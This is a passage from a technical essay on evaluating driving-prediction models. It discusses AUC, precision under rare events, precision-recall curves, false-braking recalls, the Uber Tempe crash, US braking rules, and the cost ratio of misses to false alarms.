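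Long stretches of uneventful driving can fill a test set with easy negatives. Suppose our ten gaps come from an hour's drive, and a researcher evaluates the models once per second, counting the other 3,590 seconds as negatives. If both models score these seconds below every driver who went, both AUCs round to 0.9997. Of almost 18,000 pairs, Model P puts five in the wrong order and Model Q puts six.

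Schumann and colleagues also criticise the usual practice of selecting test cases at random from traffic recordings. Such cases can range from a single car following its lane to several road users competing for the same space at a junction, so good results in the many unimportant situations can compensate for poor results in the few important ones. They therefore test models only on gap acceptance. They start each case when no other vehicle is left between the automated car and the contested space, and they exclude cases in which they cannot observe a decision.

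Uneventful cases are not always easy to classify, however. In the full highD set, the 6,025 extra drivers make up 86% of the negatives, and therefore appear in 86% of the pairs used to compute a model's AUC, yet AUC was lower on that set. This is probably because many of these drivers had a large gap beside them but stayed in their lane. A model that relies on gap size would give them high scores, making them harder negatives than drivers who wanted to change lanes but found the gap too small.

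The right version of highD depends on what the model is for. Researchers who want to know how people choose between going and waiting need data on drivers who were making that choice. But a car on the motorway has to predict what all the drivers around it will do, including those with no interest in entering its lane. It also cannot apply the filter that produced the restricted set, because the filter uses what drivers did after the gap had closed.

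### The moment of prediction

Which cases are in the test set also depends on when the model makes its prediction, because once a driver has gone there is nothing left to predict. Schumann and colleagues use three moments: when the gap opens, when the automated car is a fixed time away from the contested space, and just before the critical time, which is the last moment at which the car can still brake safely whatever the other driver does. The table gives the numbers of accepted and rejected gaps and, in brackets, the median time until the car reaches the contested space.

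| | Gap opens | Fixed time away | Just before the critical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane changes, full set | 1,406 and 7,026 (8.9 s) | 461 and 1,568 (11.8 s) | 0 and 7,025 (0.8 s) |
| Lane changes, restricted set | 1,406 and 1,001 (12.9 s) | 392 and 241 (8.7 s) | 0 and 1,000 (0.7 s) |
| Roundabout | 662 and 917 (2.5 s) | 168 and 168 (2.9 s) | 33 and 913 (1.0 s) |
| Left turns in a simulator | 703 and 724 (4.6 s) | 496 and 572 (3.5 s) | 369 and 723 (2.3 s) |

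The lane-change data contain no positives just before the critical time, because every driver who changed lanes did so earlier. AUC is therefore undefined, since it compares positives with negatives. In the roundabout data, 33 of the 662 accepted gaps (5%) remain at that point. In these cases, the driver pulled out so late that safe braking was no longer guaranteed. An AUC measured when the gap opens depends almost entirely on the other 95%, so it might be high even if the model is very poor at recognising late entries.

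The fixed time, by contrast, excludes all gaps that are too small from the start and those that drivers have already taken, as Schumann and colleagues explain in an appendix. In the full lane-change set, only about a quarter of the cases remain, and the median time left is longer than when the gaps open.

This makes it difficult to measure how much harder an early prediction is. Schumann and colleagues compared the first two moments in 96 combinations of data set, model and test conditions. AUC was higher at the moment with less time left in 59 of them, where chance alone would give about 48. They take this to support the view that earlier predictions are harder, which is plausible, since a driver who has not yet decided may show no sign of what they will do. But the two moments differ in which cases they include as well as in the time left. A cleaner test would score the same gaps at both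 moments.

Late predictions can also include easy positives. In the left-turn data, the other driver starts from a standstill, so a car that has begun to roll is usually about to turn. A model that detects this movement will have a high AUC if many drivers in the test set are already rolling. An engineer can learn little from that AUC about how well the model predicts a turn while the other car is still stationary.

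### Other roads and other drivers

When a model moves to a new road or country, the share of positives will probably change. AUC is robust to this change only under label shift, which means that the mix of cases within the positives and within the negatives stays the same. Flores and colleagues consider label shift a reasonable assumption for many medical problems, in which the disease produces the symptoms. A disease can become rarer while its symptoms stay the same. At a junction, by contrast, the driver responds to the gap. If fewer drivers go, this is often because the gaps are smaller, and then the mix of cases changes both among the drivers who go and among those who wait.

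The earlier example, in which the model's only input is whether a gap is large or small, shows how this affects AUC. To measure accuracy, we have the model predict that drivers take all large gaps and no small ones.

| | Large gaps | Drivers who take a large gap | Drivers who take a small gap | Share of positives | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original road | 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% | 0.80 | 80% |
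| Busier road | 10% | 80% | 20% | 26% | 0.64 | 80% |
| Less predictable drivers | 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 | 60% |

On the busier road, drivers and the model respond to each gap exactly as they did before, but the model's AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.64. This is because most drivers who go are now taking small gaps, and most drivers who wait face small gaps too. Accuracy stays at 80%, which makes it more stable than AUC here but not a good measure, since always predicting "wait" would be right 74% of the time.

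In the last row, the traffic is the same as on the original road but people behave differently. The share of positives is still 50%, so checking it would not reveal the change. The highest AUC any model can reach from gap size alone is now 0.60.

Combining data from several places causes another problem. Suppose drivers take 80% of the gaps at one junction and 20% at another, and the test set has equally many cases from each. A model that recognises only the junction, and gives every driver at the first one score and every driver at the second a lower one, has an AUC of 0.80 on the combined data but 0.50 at either junction alone. The pairs it orders correctly compare drivers at different junctions, which doesn't help a car that has to decide about the driver in front of it. Flores and colleagues mention recent criticism that AUC breaks down poorly into results for subgroups. Calculating AUC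 separately for each junction avoids this problem, if each has enough positives.

Such differences are likely in practice. The lane-change and roundabout recordings both come from Germany, and the left turns come from a simulator. Drivers also cut in closer ahead of Waymo's cars than ahead of human-driven ones, so a model tested only on encounters between human drivers may have a different AUC in an automated car, even on the same roads.

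### Errors in the labels

A test set can also contain wrong labels, for example if an annotator marks a pedestrian as crossing who in fact stayed on the kerb. Random errors pull AUC towards 0.5. Ushio and colleagues work out the effect on the best achievable AUC when each label has a probability ν of being swapped for a random one. If the random labels have the same share of positives as the real ones, then

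AUC with errors = (1 − ν) × AUC without errors + ν/2.

When ν is 10%, an AUC of 0.90 falls to 0.86. Some of the random labels are correct by chance, so if a fifth of the cases are positive, only about 3% of all labels end up wrong. The same formula holds for any model whose scores are unrelated to the label errors. The AUCs of all such models move towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so their ranking stays the same.

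Labeling errors that affect one class more than the other can distort the AUC more. For example, suppose a model has an AUC of 0.90 on 1,000 correctly labeled cases, 25 of which are positive. If annotators mislabel ten random negatives as positives, only 1% of the labels are wrong, but those ten make up more than a quarter of the 35 cases labeled positive. The measured AUC falls to about 0.79.

The effect also depends on which cases are mislabeled. If the driver at the bottom of Model P's list really waited, the label is wrong and the model's true AUC on these ten gaps is 1.0. Hesitant drivers, who edge forward and then stop, are among the hardest to label and probably also among the hardest to predict. A very low-scoring positive is worth checking against the recording before concluding that the model is wrong.

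## Does the rarity of crashes make AUC misleading?

A common objection to AUC is that it doesn't show how many alarms will be false when positives are rare, because it stays the same when only the share of positives changes. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) explains that the false positive rate divides the false alarms by the number of negatives, so when negatives are abundant, even a low rate can mean many false alarms. Salako and Muhammad (2026) give the same warning for automated driving in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*.

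Suppose a system has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05. Joining this point to (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the ROC plot with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.925, which most researchers would consider high. The table shows the results for 100,000 cases.

| Share of positives | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 20% | 18,000 | 4,000 | 82% |
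| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

The ROC curve is the same in every row. The precision follows from a simple product:

correct alarms / false alarms = (true positive rate / false positive rate) × (positives / negatives).

If a system's true positive rate is 18 times its false positive rate, it gives 18 correct alarms for each false one when positive and negative cases are equally common. When only one case in 1,000 is positive, the same system gives about 55 false alarms for each correct one. For half of its alarms to be correct when positives are that rare, its true positive rate would have to be 999 times its false positive rate, for example 0.90 against 0.0009.

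Points like that lie in the leftmost thousandth of the ROC plot. This strip has an area of only 0.001, so a model that catches most positives within it gains at most 0.001 of AUC there over a model that catches none. A high AUC therefore can't show that alarms for a rare event will usually be correct. It accurately measures how well the model ranks cases, but it describes rates, not counts. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) similarly notes that AUC favours neither class but does not reflect absolute error counts.

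### Crash prediction from traffic data

Crash-risk models use measurements such as speed and traffic volume to predict whether a crash will happen on a stretch of road in the next few minutes. Because crashes are rare, researchers usually keep every crash and sample a few non-crash periods for each, which is called case-control sampling. Yang, Zhao and Antoniou (2020), in *Utilizing Import Vector Machines to Identify Dangerous Pro-active Traffic Conditions*, compared 524 periods before crashes on Shanghai expressways with 2,090 non-crash periods. For each crash, they used data from the same place and time of day on four randomly chosen crash-free days. Their best model had an AUC of 0.809 on the test data.

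They stopped at four non-crash periods per crash because earlier studies had found that more would add almost no statistical power, just as extra negatives barely narrow the confidence interval of an AUC. *A Review of Data Analytic Applications in Road Traffic Safety. Part 1* found ratios as high as ten to one, and notes that it is unclear in many studies whether the non-crash periods were matched to the crashes.

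Random sampling of the negatives does not bias AUC, but it inflates precision. A precision calculated on Yang and colleagues' data would apply to a road where one period in five ends in a crash. *Real-Time Lane-Level Crash Detection on Freeways Using Sparse Telematics Data* (2025) shows how large the effect can be. Its system uses data sent by vehicles to detect crashes that have already happened. It found 62 of 83 crashes and raised three false alarms in 491 non-crash cases, for a precision of 95.4%. With 1,000 non-crash cases per crash instead of six, the same detection and false alarm rates would give a precision of about 11%. That figure is uncertain because three false alarms are too few to estimate the false alarm rate well. The rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.8%, which would put the precision between 37% and 4%.

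Han and colleagues built their secondary-crash model, which they have also tried in live use, with a target ratio of four negatives per secondary crash. Its AUC was 0.952. At that ratio, catching 91% of secondary crashes with a false positive rate of 20% gives a precision of 53%. Precision falls to about 10% when secondary crashes make up 2.5% of all crashes, which is their real share.

The model then ran in a Florida traffic management centre from 1 November to 18 December 2023, where it predicted 19 of 24 secondary crashes with a false positive rate of 34%. After each crash, it made 720 predictions, scoring the crash segment and five segments upstream every minute for two hours. If the 34% refers to single predictions, an ordinary crash with no secondary crash would produce about 245 false ones, although many of these would merge into one long warning. If it refers to whole crashes, the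 staff would have received only about 225 false warnings during the entire trial, assuming the freeways had as many ordinary crashes as in 2019–2022, about 14 a day. With 19 correct warnings, that is a precision of 8%.

Both rates were worse in live use than in the test. The rarity of secondary crashes cannot explain this, because neither rate depends on the share of positives. The lower true positive rate may be due to chance, since there were only 24 crashes, but the negatives probably differed too. One component of the model distinguishes traffic before secondary crashes from traffic at crash-free times, with an AUC of 0.902. Another distinguishes traffic before secondary crashes from traffic after ordinary crashes, with an AUC of only 0.744. In the control centre the system runs only after a crash, when traffic is already disturbed, so crash-free periods are easier negatives than those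 in live use. Easier negatives raise the AUC, and sampling more crash-free periods would not correct this.

Other crash models would produce even more false alarms. Cai, Camarcat and colleagues (2025), in *A new spatiotemporal convolutional neural network model for short-term crash prediction*, divided a year on the British M1 motorway into half-hours. In the southbound direction, their model correctly classified 75.3% of crashes and 81.6% of non-crashes. Misclassifying 18.4% of non-crashes means almost nine false alarms a day for each stretch of road the model scores, because a day has 48 half-hours. The year's data contained 244 crashes in both directions combined.

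*High-Resolution Road Vehicle Collision Prediction for the City of Montreal* (Hébert, Guédon and colleagues, 2019) treats each road segment during each hour as one case. The data covered about 2.3 billion cases and 134,489 usable collision records. The researchers sampled 0.1% of the cases as negatives (cases without a collision), or 17 per collision, and their model caught 85% of collisions at a false positive rate of 13%. Those rates give a precision (the share of flagged cases that had a collision) of 28% in the sample but only 0.04% across the city, with about 2,600 false alarms for each correct one. In an average hour, the model would flag about 5,700 of Montreal's 44,111 road segments and catch about two collisions.

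Such a model can still be useful. Hébert and colleagues say their model cannot predict whether a collision will occur, only where and when the risk is well above average. A road segment flagged for a given hour is about 6.5 times as likely as an average one to have a collision in that hour. This may be enough to decide where to send patrols, but it isn't enough to justify making a car brake on every flagged street.

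### The precision-recall curve

For rare events, researchers often propose plotting precision against recall, instead of the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and using the area under that curve. They usually calculate this area by finding the precision at the threshold that just catches each positive, then averaging over all positives. For Model P, the five precisions are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, so the area is 0.90. For Model Q, it is 0.76. Random scores give an area about equal to the share of positives, so an area of 0.05 can be no better than guessing on one data set and much better than guessing on another.

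The best-known argument for the precision-recall curve comes from Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They simulated two models that both had an AUC of 0.8, one of which ranked more of its positives near the top of the list, and tested each on 1,000 positives with either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. At the threshold where the other model caught 500 positives, it raised 160 false alarms with 1,000 negatives and 1,600 with 10,000. Its precision dropped from about 75% to about 25%, but its point on the ROC plot did not move. The area under its precision-recall curve also fell, and that area was higher for the model that was stronger at the top.

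Saito and Rehmsmeier then compared five programs that search for genes for microRNAs, short molecules that regulate other genes. One test set, from a worm genome, had 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. RNAmicro had the highest AUC, 0.886, but a precision-recall area of only 0.054. MiRFinder had an AUC of 0.772 and a precision-recall area of 0.106, the highest of the five. Anyone planning to check only the top candidates in the laboratory would have done better with MiRFinder.

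*VAE-Inf* (2026), which presents a method for data with few positives, cites this work for the view that a large improvement in identifying positives may hardly change AUC. This is true of improvements near the top of the list. If a positive moves from below 1,000 of 100,000 negatives to below only ten, it passes less than 1% of them, so AUC barely changes, but precision at that point can improve greatly. A positive that moves up from the bottom past most of the negatives raises AUC much more.

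*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports both AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve, and describes the precision-recall area as better suited to real-world data. It also gives each method's precision when finding 30%, 50% and 70% of collisions. It leaves out 100% because every method had to flag almost everything to find the last collision, which brought precision close to the share of positives in the data.

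### Which improvements each area favours

McDermott, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim that the precision-recall area is the better measure when positives are rare. They consider the smallest improvement to a ranked list, swapping a positive with the negative directly above it. Each swap corrects one pair, so it always raises AUC by the same amount, but it raises the precision-recall area more when it is nearer the top of the list.

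| Places swapped | AUC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|
| Model Q, second and third | 0.76 to 0.80 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Model Q, fifth and sixth | 0.76 to 0.80 | 0.76 to 0.79 |
| Model P, ninth and tenth | 0.80 to 0.84 | 0.90 to 0.91 |

The reason is visible when both areas are written as averages over the positives. Let F be the false positive rate at the threshold that just catches a given positive, and A the share of all cases that the system flags at that threshold. Then

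AUC = 1 − average of F

precision-recall area = 1 − (share of negatives) × average of (F / A).

Dividing by A magnifies the effect of a false alarm near the top of the list, where A is small, but barely changes it near the bottom, where A is close to 1. This extra weight on the top exists whether positives are rare or common, and McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two areas should depend on what the model is for, not on class balance.

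Rare positives can make the preference extreme. Suppose we replace each of the five waiting drivers in the example with 1,000 identical ones. The AUCs stay at 0.80 for Model P and 0.76 for Model Q, but the precision-recall areas become 0.80 and 0.20. Model P, however, put a driver who pulled out at the very bottom of its list. A car that must not miss any of the five drivers who pulled out would need a threshold so low that it slowed for everybody with Model P, but for 40% of the waiting drivers with Model Q. Model Q is clearly better for this purpose, yet Model P scores slightly higher on AUC and much higher on precision-recall area.

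McDermott and colleagues make the same point about screening for a serious disease such as cancer. When a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, a suitable measure would give the most weight to correcting mistakes among the low scores, however rare the disease is. The area under the precision-recall curve instead gives the most weight to corrections among the high scores, and AUC treats all scores alike. They recommend favouring high scores when a laboratory can test only a few of many candidate drugs. That reasoning also applies to a traffic control room that can respond to only a few warnings a day, but not to an automated car, which has to deal with every driver it meets, including those with low scores.

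They also found that selecting a model by its precision-recall area can favor groups with a larger share of positives. In a simulation, positives made up 5% of one group and 1% of the other, and the model had an AUC of about 0.85 in both. When they repeatedly chose the change that most increased the overall precision-recall area, the model improved far more for the first group, and in one version of the experiment its AUC for the second group fell. Choosing changes by AUC improved both groups about equally. On four real data sets the effect was milder, and the results were mixed where the groups had similar shares of positives. A developer who selects a driving model by its precision-recall area could therefore improve predictions at junctions where drivers often pull out and neglect junctions where they seldom do.

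Saito and Rehmsmeier are still right that people need to know the precision they will get in practice. Control-room staff should know before installing a system that 92% of its warnings may be false. But they can calculate that from the true-positive rate, the false-positive rate and the real share of positives, so they don't need to choose the model by the area under its precision-recall curve.

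### How rare an event is and how bad it is to miss

A rare event is not necessarily a harmful one to miss, though discussions of imbalanced data often assume it is. The rarer the event, the more false alarms accompany each correct one. How many false alarms are worth accepting depends on how much harm a missed event does compared with a false alarm.

In the simulator study of left turns, the drivers went first in 47% of cases. Positives were common, so a reasonably good model would have high precision, but a miss could still mean a collision. Missing a rare event can also be fairly harmless, depending on the system's purpose. One crash that the lane-level detector missed involved a vehicle that pulled onto the shoulder and caught fire without disturbing traffic. It was serious for the people inside, but *Real-Time Lane-Level Crash Detection on Freeways Using Sparse Telematics Data* places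 it outside the scope of the system, which is meant to detect effects on traffic.

A system that raises 55 false alarms for each correct alarm may be acceptable if the car only eases off the accelerator, and intolerable if it brakes hard each time, though its precision is 1.8% in both cases. In 100,000 cases with one positive in 1,000, that system misses ten events and raises 4,995 false alarms. If half of the cases are positive, it misses 5,000 events and raises 2,500 false alarms. The share of positives changes these counts but not the harm done by a collision with a driver who pulls out.

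## How unequal are the consequences of the two errors on the road?

A miss can end in a collision, while a false alarm usually delays the car by a few seconds. But a miss does no harm if the car corrects it in time, and a false alarm can also cause a collision with the vehicle behind. How much worse a miss is depends largely on how close the car is to the hazard when it makes the error.

### From the opening of the gap to its closing

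The critical time is the car's last chance to brake safely. It normally falls after the gap opens and before the car enters the contested space, which closes the gap. Schumann and colleagues define it as the moment when the time until the car arrives equals the time it needs to brake. The calculation assumes a safe rate of braking, not the hardest possible, so a car that has just passed the critical time may still be able to stop by braking harshly.

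Stopping from speed v within distance d requires a deceleration of v²/2d. If a car travelling at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) is t seconds away at that speed, d is 14t metres and the required deceleration is 7/t metres per second squared. The table leaves out the short delay before the brakes take hold.

| Time until the car arrives | Distance | Deceleration needed to stop in time |
|---|---|---|
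| 5 s | 70 m | 1.4 m/s² |
| 3 s | 42 m | 2.3 m/s² |
| 2 s | 28 m | 3.5 m/s² |
| 1 s | 14 m | 7.0 m/s² |
| 0.7 s | 9.8 m | 10.0 m/s² |

An engineer who considers 4 m/s² safe would place this car's critical time 1.75 seconds before arrival. The deceleration in the last row is roughly the limit for a good car on a dry road.

When the car is still five seconds away, both errors have minor consequences. After a false alarm, the car slows down slightly, detects that the other driver is still waiting and speeds up again. After a miss, it keeps its speed and makes a new prediction a fraction of a second later. The miss does harm only if it lasts until the critical time, which can happen because the model may keep making wrong predictions about the same driver for the same reason.

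Near the critical time, both errors become serious. A false alarm makes the car brake firmly for a driver who was going to wait. A miss may leave the car only harsh braking, swerving or a collision. Schumann and colleagues regard the critical time as the last moment at which a prediction is useful for planning, although a later alarm can still reduce the speed of a crash. They place their latest test slightly before the critical time to leave the car time for its calculations. One of their measures, the true negative rate under perfect recall (TNR-PR), allows no misses.

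How often drivers go this late depends on the manoeuvre. A late miss was possible in the simulated left turns, where about half of the drivers who turned had yet to enter the contested space. It was impossible in the German lane changes, which had all begun earlier.

### What a needless brake can do

A driver who sees no reason for the car in front to brake may react too late. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), collects reports of such incidents, and how often these incidents led to a crash varies greatly.

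In May 2026, Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles, mostly Tucson SUVs, because they could brake suddenly and earlier than their drivers expected. According to Hyundai's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), the company had received 376 reports in 18 months. In four of them, a vehicle following closely had hit the Hyundai, allegedly injuring four people in total. Hyundai traced the problem to camera software that it had "conservatively tuned" to detect impending frontal crashes. The remedy is software whose timing better matches what drivers expect, which in the terms used here means raising a threshold that Hyundai had set too low.

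Heavy trucks have a worse record. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers about 250,000 Daimler trucks that may brake for obstacles that are not there. Of 347 reports, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a fatality. Daimler told the agency that the vast majority of false activations are very brief and slow the truck by 5 mph. NHTSA still began a more detailed stage of the investigation in October 2025.

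Reports about the Honda Insight and Passport are far fewer but include a similar proportion of crashes. Insurance Journal (2024) reported 46 complaints about 250,712 vehicles, including three crashes or fires and two injuries. NHTSA has since upgraded that investigation too, according to TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem*.

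Tesla's "phantom braking" drew many complaints, but NHTSA identified no collisions. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (NHTSA, 2026) counts 25,900 cars with reports, out of 695,000. The fault occurred in Tesla's cruise control and driver-assistance functions, which are separate from its emergency braking. The car typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override it. NHTSA closed the case in June 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but did not rule out a defect.

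The share of reports that involve a crash ranges from zero for Tesla to about 1% for Hyundai and 7% for the Daimler trucks. These shares don't measure the chance that a needless brake causes a crash. Drivers probably report most crashes but few harmless incidents, so the true chance is likely much lower for the Hyundais and the trucks. The differences between the cases are still informative, because a brief loss of speed that the driver can override is a different event from a truck braking hard in front of traffic.

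When a system warns the driver instead of braking, a false alarm can contribute to a collision months later, because a driver who has learned to ignore warnings may ignore a correct one. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, note that people came to dislike false warnings from other technologies. They also calculate that most collision warnings will be false because collisions are so rare, which is the same precision problem as in crash prediction. The argument explains how the harm could occur, but it is too general to estimate the loss for a modern car.

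### When avoiding false alarms causes misses

Engineers can also cause misses directly, by programming a system not to respond when a false alarm is likely. In an investigation of Ford's hands-free driving system, BlueCruise, NHTSA found that Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control not to respond to stationary objects when approaching them at 62 mph or more. Ford did this because the sensors might falsely detect such objects at long distances. The rule prevents these false alarms, but it also keeps the cruise control from responding to a vehicle that is actually stopped in the lane.

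In 2024, two Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at highway speeds, and people died in both crashes. In a news release, the National Transportation Safety Board said that the drivers' overreliance on the system contributed to both (NTSB, 2026). It also found that the driver in the Philadelphia crash was impaired by alcohol, was probably distracted by a phone and was going about 27 mph over the limit. Because the crashes had so many other causes, we cannot tell from them how much difference Ford's rule made.

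On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB report describes what the software did in an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation where the car could avoid a collision only by decelerating at more than 7 m/s² or changing its deceleration faster than 5 m/s³.

1. The system suppressed emergency braking for one second, a step that Uber called action suppression. During that second, it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The human operator could also take over, but the car gave no alert.
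2. If the danger remained and the car could still avoid a collision within the two limits, it braked as hard as they allowed.
3. If it could not, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It did not brake hard merely to make the impact less severe.

Uber told the investigators that it had introduced action suppression because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car carry out extreme manoeuvres for no reason. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode over the previous year and a half, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The counts do not show how many followed needless braking.

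In Tempe, the system detected the woman early but classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". With each switch it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. It had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk and never classified her as one. For more than four seconds, it predicted that she would stay where she was or continue along the next lane. Any one of these wrong predictions would have been harmless if the next one had corrected it.

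The system recognised the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact, after the critical time had passed, even if we count braking within Uber's own limits as safe. A car travelling at 44 mph needs about 41 metres to stop within those limits, so the critical time was roughly two seconds before impact. Action suppression then took up one second of the remaining 1.2, during which the car travelled another 19 metres. The car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

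By a rough estimate from the NTSB's figures, the car's speed at impact would have been about 35 mph if it had braked immediately and as hard as Uber's limits allowed. The improvement is small because one of those limits, on sudden changes in braking, let the force build up only slowly. With a full 7 m/s² from the start, the speed would have been about 18 mph, so that limit mattered more than the one-second wait.

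Braking earlier could also have given the woman time to get out of the way. The car's built-in emergency braking system was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo, which built the car, simulated the crash with that system on. In the simulation, the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact, and the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of how she walked. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. But Volvo assumed perfect sensors, which is generous for a crash in which recognition was the main difficulty.

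The NTSB concluded that the crash was probably caused by the operator looking at her phone instead of monitoring the road, and that Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks contributed. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as allowed even when braking can only make a crash less severe.

Taking a second to check an alarm does little harm when the car is still five seconds from the hazard. Uber's system waited only in emergencies, when a second mattered most. Uber put the check there because a false alarm at that point would cause the harshest braking. The best solution is to recognise the hazard earlier, when a mistake does less harm.

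### How the US braking rule treats the two errors

Regulators have to decide how much false braking to accept in return for fewer collisions. The American standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, sets a strict requirement for misses and a looser one for false alarms. Under the current version, explained in NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), new cars and other light vehicles must brake automatically when a collision with a vehicle ahead or a pedestrian is imminent. In track tests at speeds of up to 100 km/h, they must not touch the dummy vehicle or pedestrian.

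Carmakers asked NHTSA to allow a few failed runs, for example two in seven, and contact at up to 10 km/h. NHTSA refused both requests. It calls hitting a person unacceptable at any speed and estimates that even an impact below 5 mph injures the pedestrian in about four cases out of five. It also refused to let manufacturers fit a switch that only turns automatic braking off, so a driver annoyed by false braking cannot disable it that way.

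The standard has only two test scenarios for false alarms, which NHTSA admits are not comprehensive. The agency says false alarms arise in too many situations for a fixed test to cover, so it handles the rest case by case through investigations and recalls, like those of Daimler and Hyundai.

Carmakers argued that the strict test for misses would cause more false alarms. Toyota said cars would have to brake earlier at high speeds, before it is clear what the driver ahead intends to do. Volkswagen made a similar point about pedestrians, who may change course on their own. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, presented a simulation in which a car had 0.35 seconds to respond to a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstruction. It argued that a human driver following the car could not react that quickly.

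NHTSA called these objections largely speculative. The simulation shows why a sudden stop is dangerous for the car behind, but not that false alarms will become more frequent. NHTSA also found too little data to estimate how often false braking occurs, and assumed that the rate would stay the same as in current cars. Since it put the benefits of the rule at 17 to 21 times the costs, it thought additional rear-end crashes were unlikely to make the costs exceed the benefits.

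Who is right depends on whether the technology improves. With an unchanged model, fewer misses usually mean more false alarms, but a better model can reduce both. In 2024, NHTSA cited tests in which the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary target at 70 km/h on every run rose from 10% to 56% in one model year. But in a press release of 24 November 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA's administrator said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025-model vehicles still had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light.

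The extension is only a proposal so far, despite the title of the release. It would move the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA is also asking for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected stops, which it lacked in 2024. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the change "an unnecessary delay" in Perez (2026), *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. A court challenge to the rule has been on hold since February 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

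Most new cars will have automatic braking whatever happens to the deadline, so the dispute is about how well these systems must perform. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have kept a voluntary promise to fit automatic braking to nearly all the light vehicles they sell in the United States.

### Estimating a cost ratio

The cost ratio is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. Each of these is an average over many errors, most of which end harmlessly:

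cost of a miss = chance that it leads to a collision × cost of the collision

cost of a false alarm = cost of the needless stop + chance of a rear-end crash × cost of that crash.

In arguing against allowing low-speed contact with pedestrians, NHTSA estimates that it would lead to an additional 2,192 minor injuries, 31 moderate ones, three serious ones and one death each year. The agency values this harm at $179.1 million, or about $80,000 for each of the 2,227 people. The average for all pedestrian collisions would be higher, because this estimate covers only impacts at up to about 10 km/h, and faster ones do more harm.

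Suppose a car is close to its critical time and has to predict whether a pedestrian will step into the road. The example uses these assumptions:

- A collision injures one pedestrian and costs $80,000.
- One miss in 20 leads to a collision. In the other cases, the pedestrian stops or the car still manages to brake.
- A needless stop costs $1 in delay and discomfort.
- One needless stop in 1,000 leads to a rear-end crash.
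- A rear-end crash costs $20,000. NHTSA puts the chance of injury at about 24% when the two vehicles' speeds differ by 10 mph, and a quarter of $80,000 is $20,000. The agency warns that its data on such crashes are imprecise, and the injuries may also be more serious on average than those behind the $80,000.

Only the two crash costs are based on official figures, the second one loosely, and the other values are guesses. With these values, a miss costs $80,000/20, or $4,000, and a false alarm costs $1 + $20, or $21, so a miss costs about 190 times as much as a false alarm.

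Nearly all of the $21 comes from the risk of a rear-end crash. Counting only the delay would put the cost of a false alarm at $1 and the cost ratio at 4,000, about 20 times too high under the same assumptions.

The next table changes the guesses but keeps the two crash costs the same. In the second and third rows, the chance of a rear-end crash is 1 in 100, about the share among Hyundai's reports, and 1 in 10,000, which is closer to Tesla's record. In the last row, the car is still far away, so it can correct a miss in time, and a false alarm only makes it slow gently, which costs 10 cents.

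| | Misses that lead to a collision | False alarms that lead to a rear-end crash | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 | $4,000 | $21 | 190 |
| Forgiving pedestrian, close traffic behind | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | $800 | $201 | 4 |
| Dangerous crossing, little traffic behind | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,000 | $40,000 | $3 | 13,000 |
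| Prediction made early | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.80 | $0.12 | 7 |

Close to the critical time, the ratio ranges from 4 to 13,000, even though none of the guesses is absurd. If a collision with the pedestrian cost $800,000 instead of $80,000, as it might at a higher speed, every ratio would be ten times as large. The early prediction has a ratio of 7 but, more importantly, both errors cost less than a dollar. A different guess about how often the car fails to correct an early miss would change that ratio considerably without making either error expensive.

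A cost ratio of 190 means that preventing one miss is worth up to 190 false alarms. The system described earlier, which gives 55 false alarms for each correct alarm when one case in 1,000 is positive, would be worth having at that ratio but would do more harm than good at a ratio of 4.

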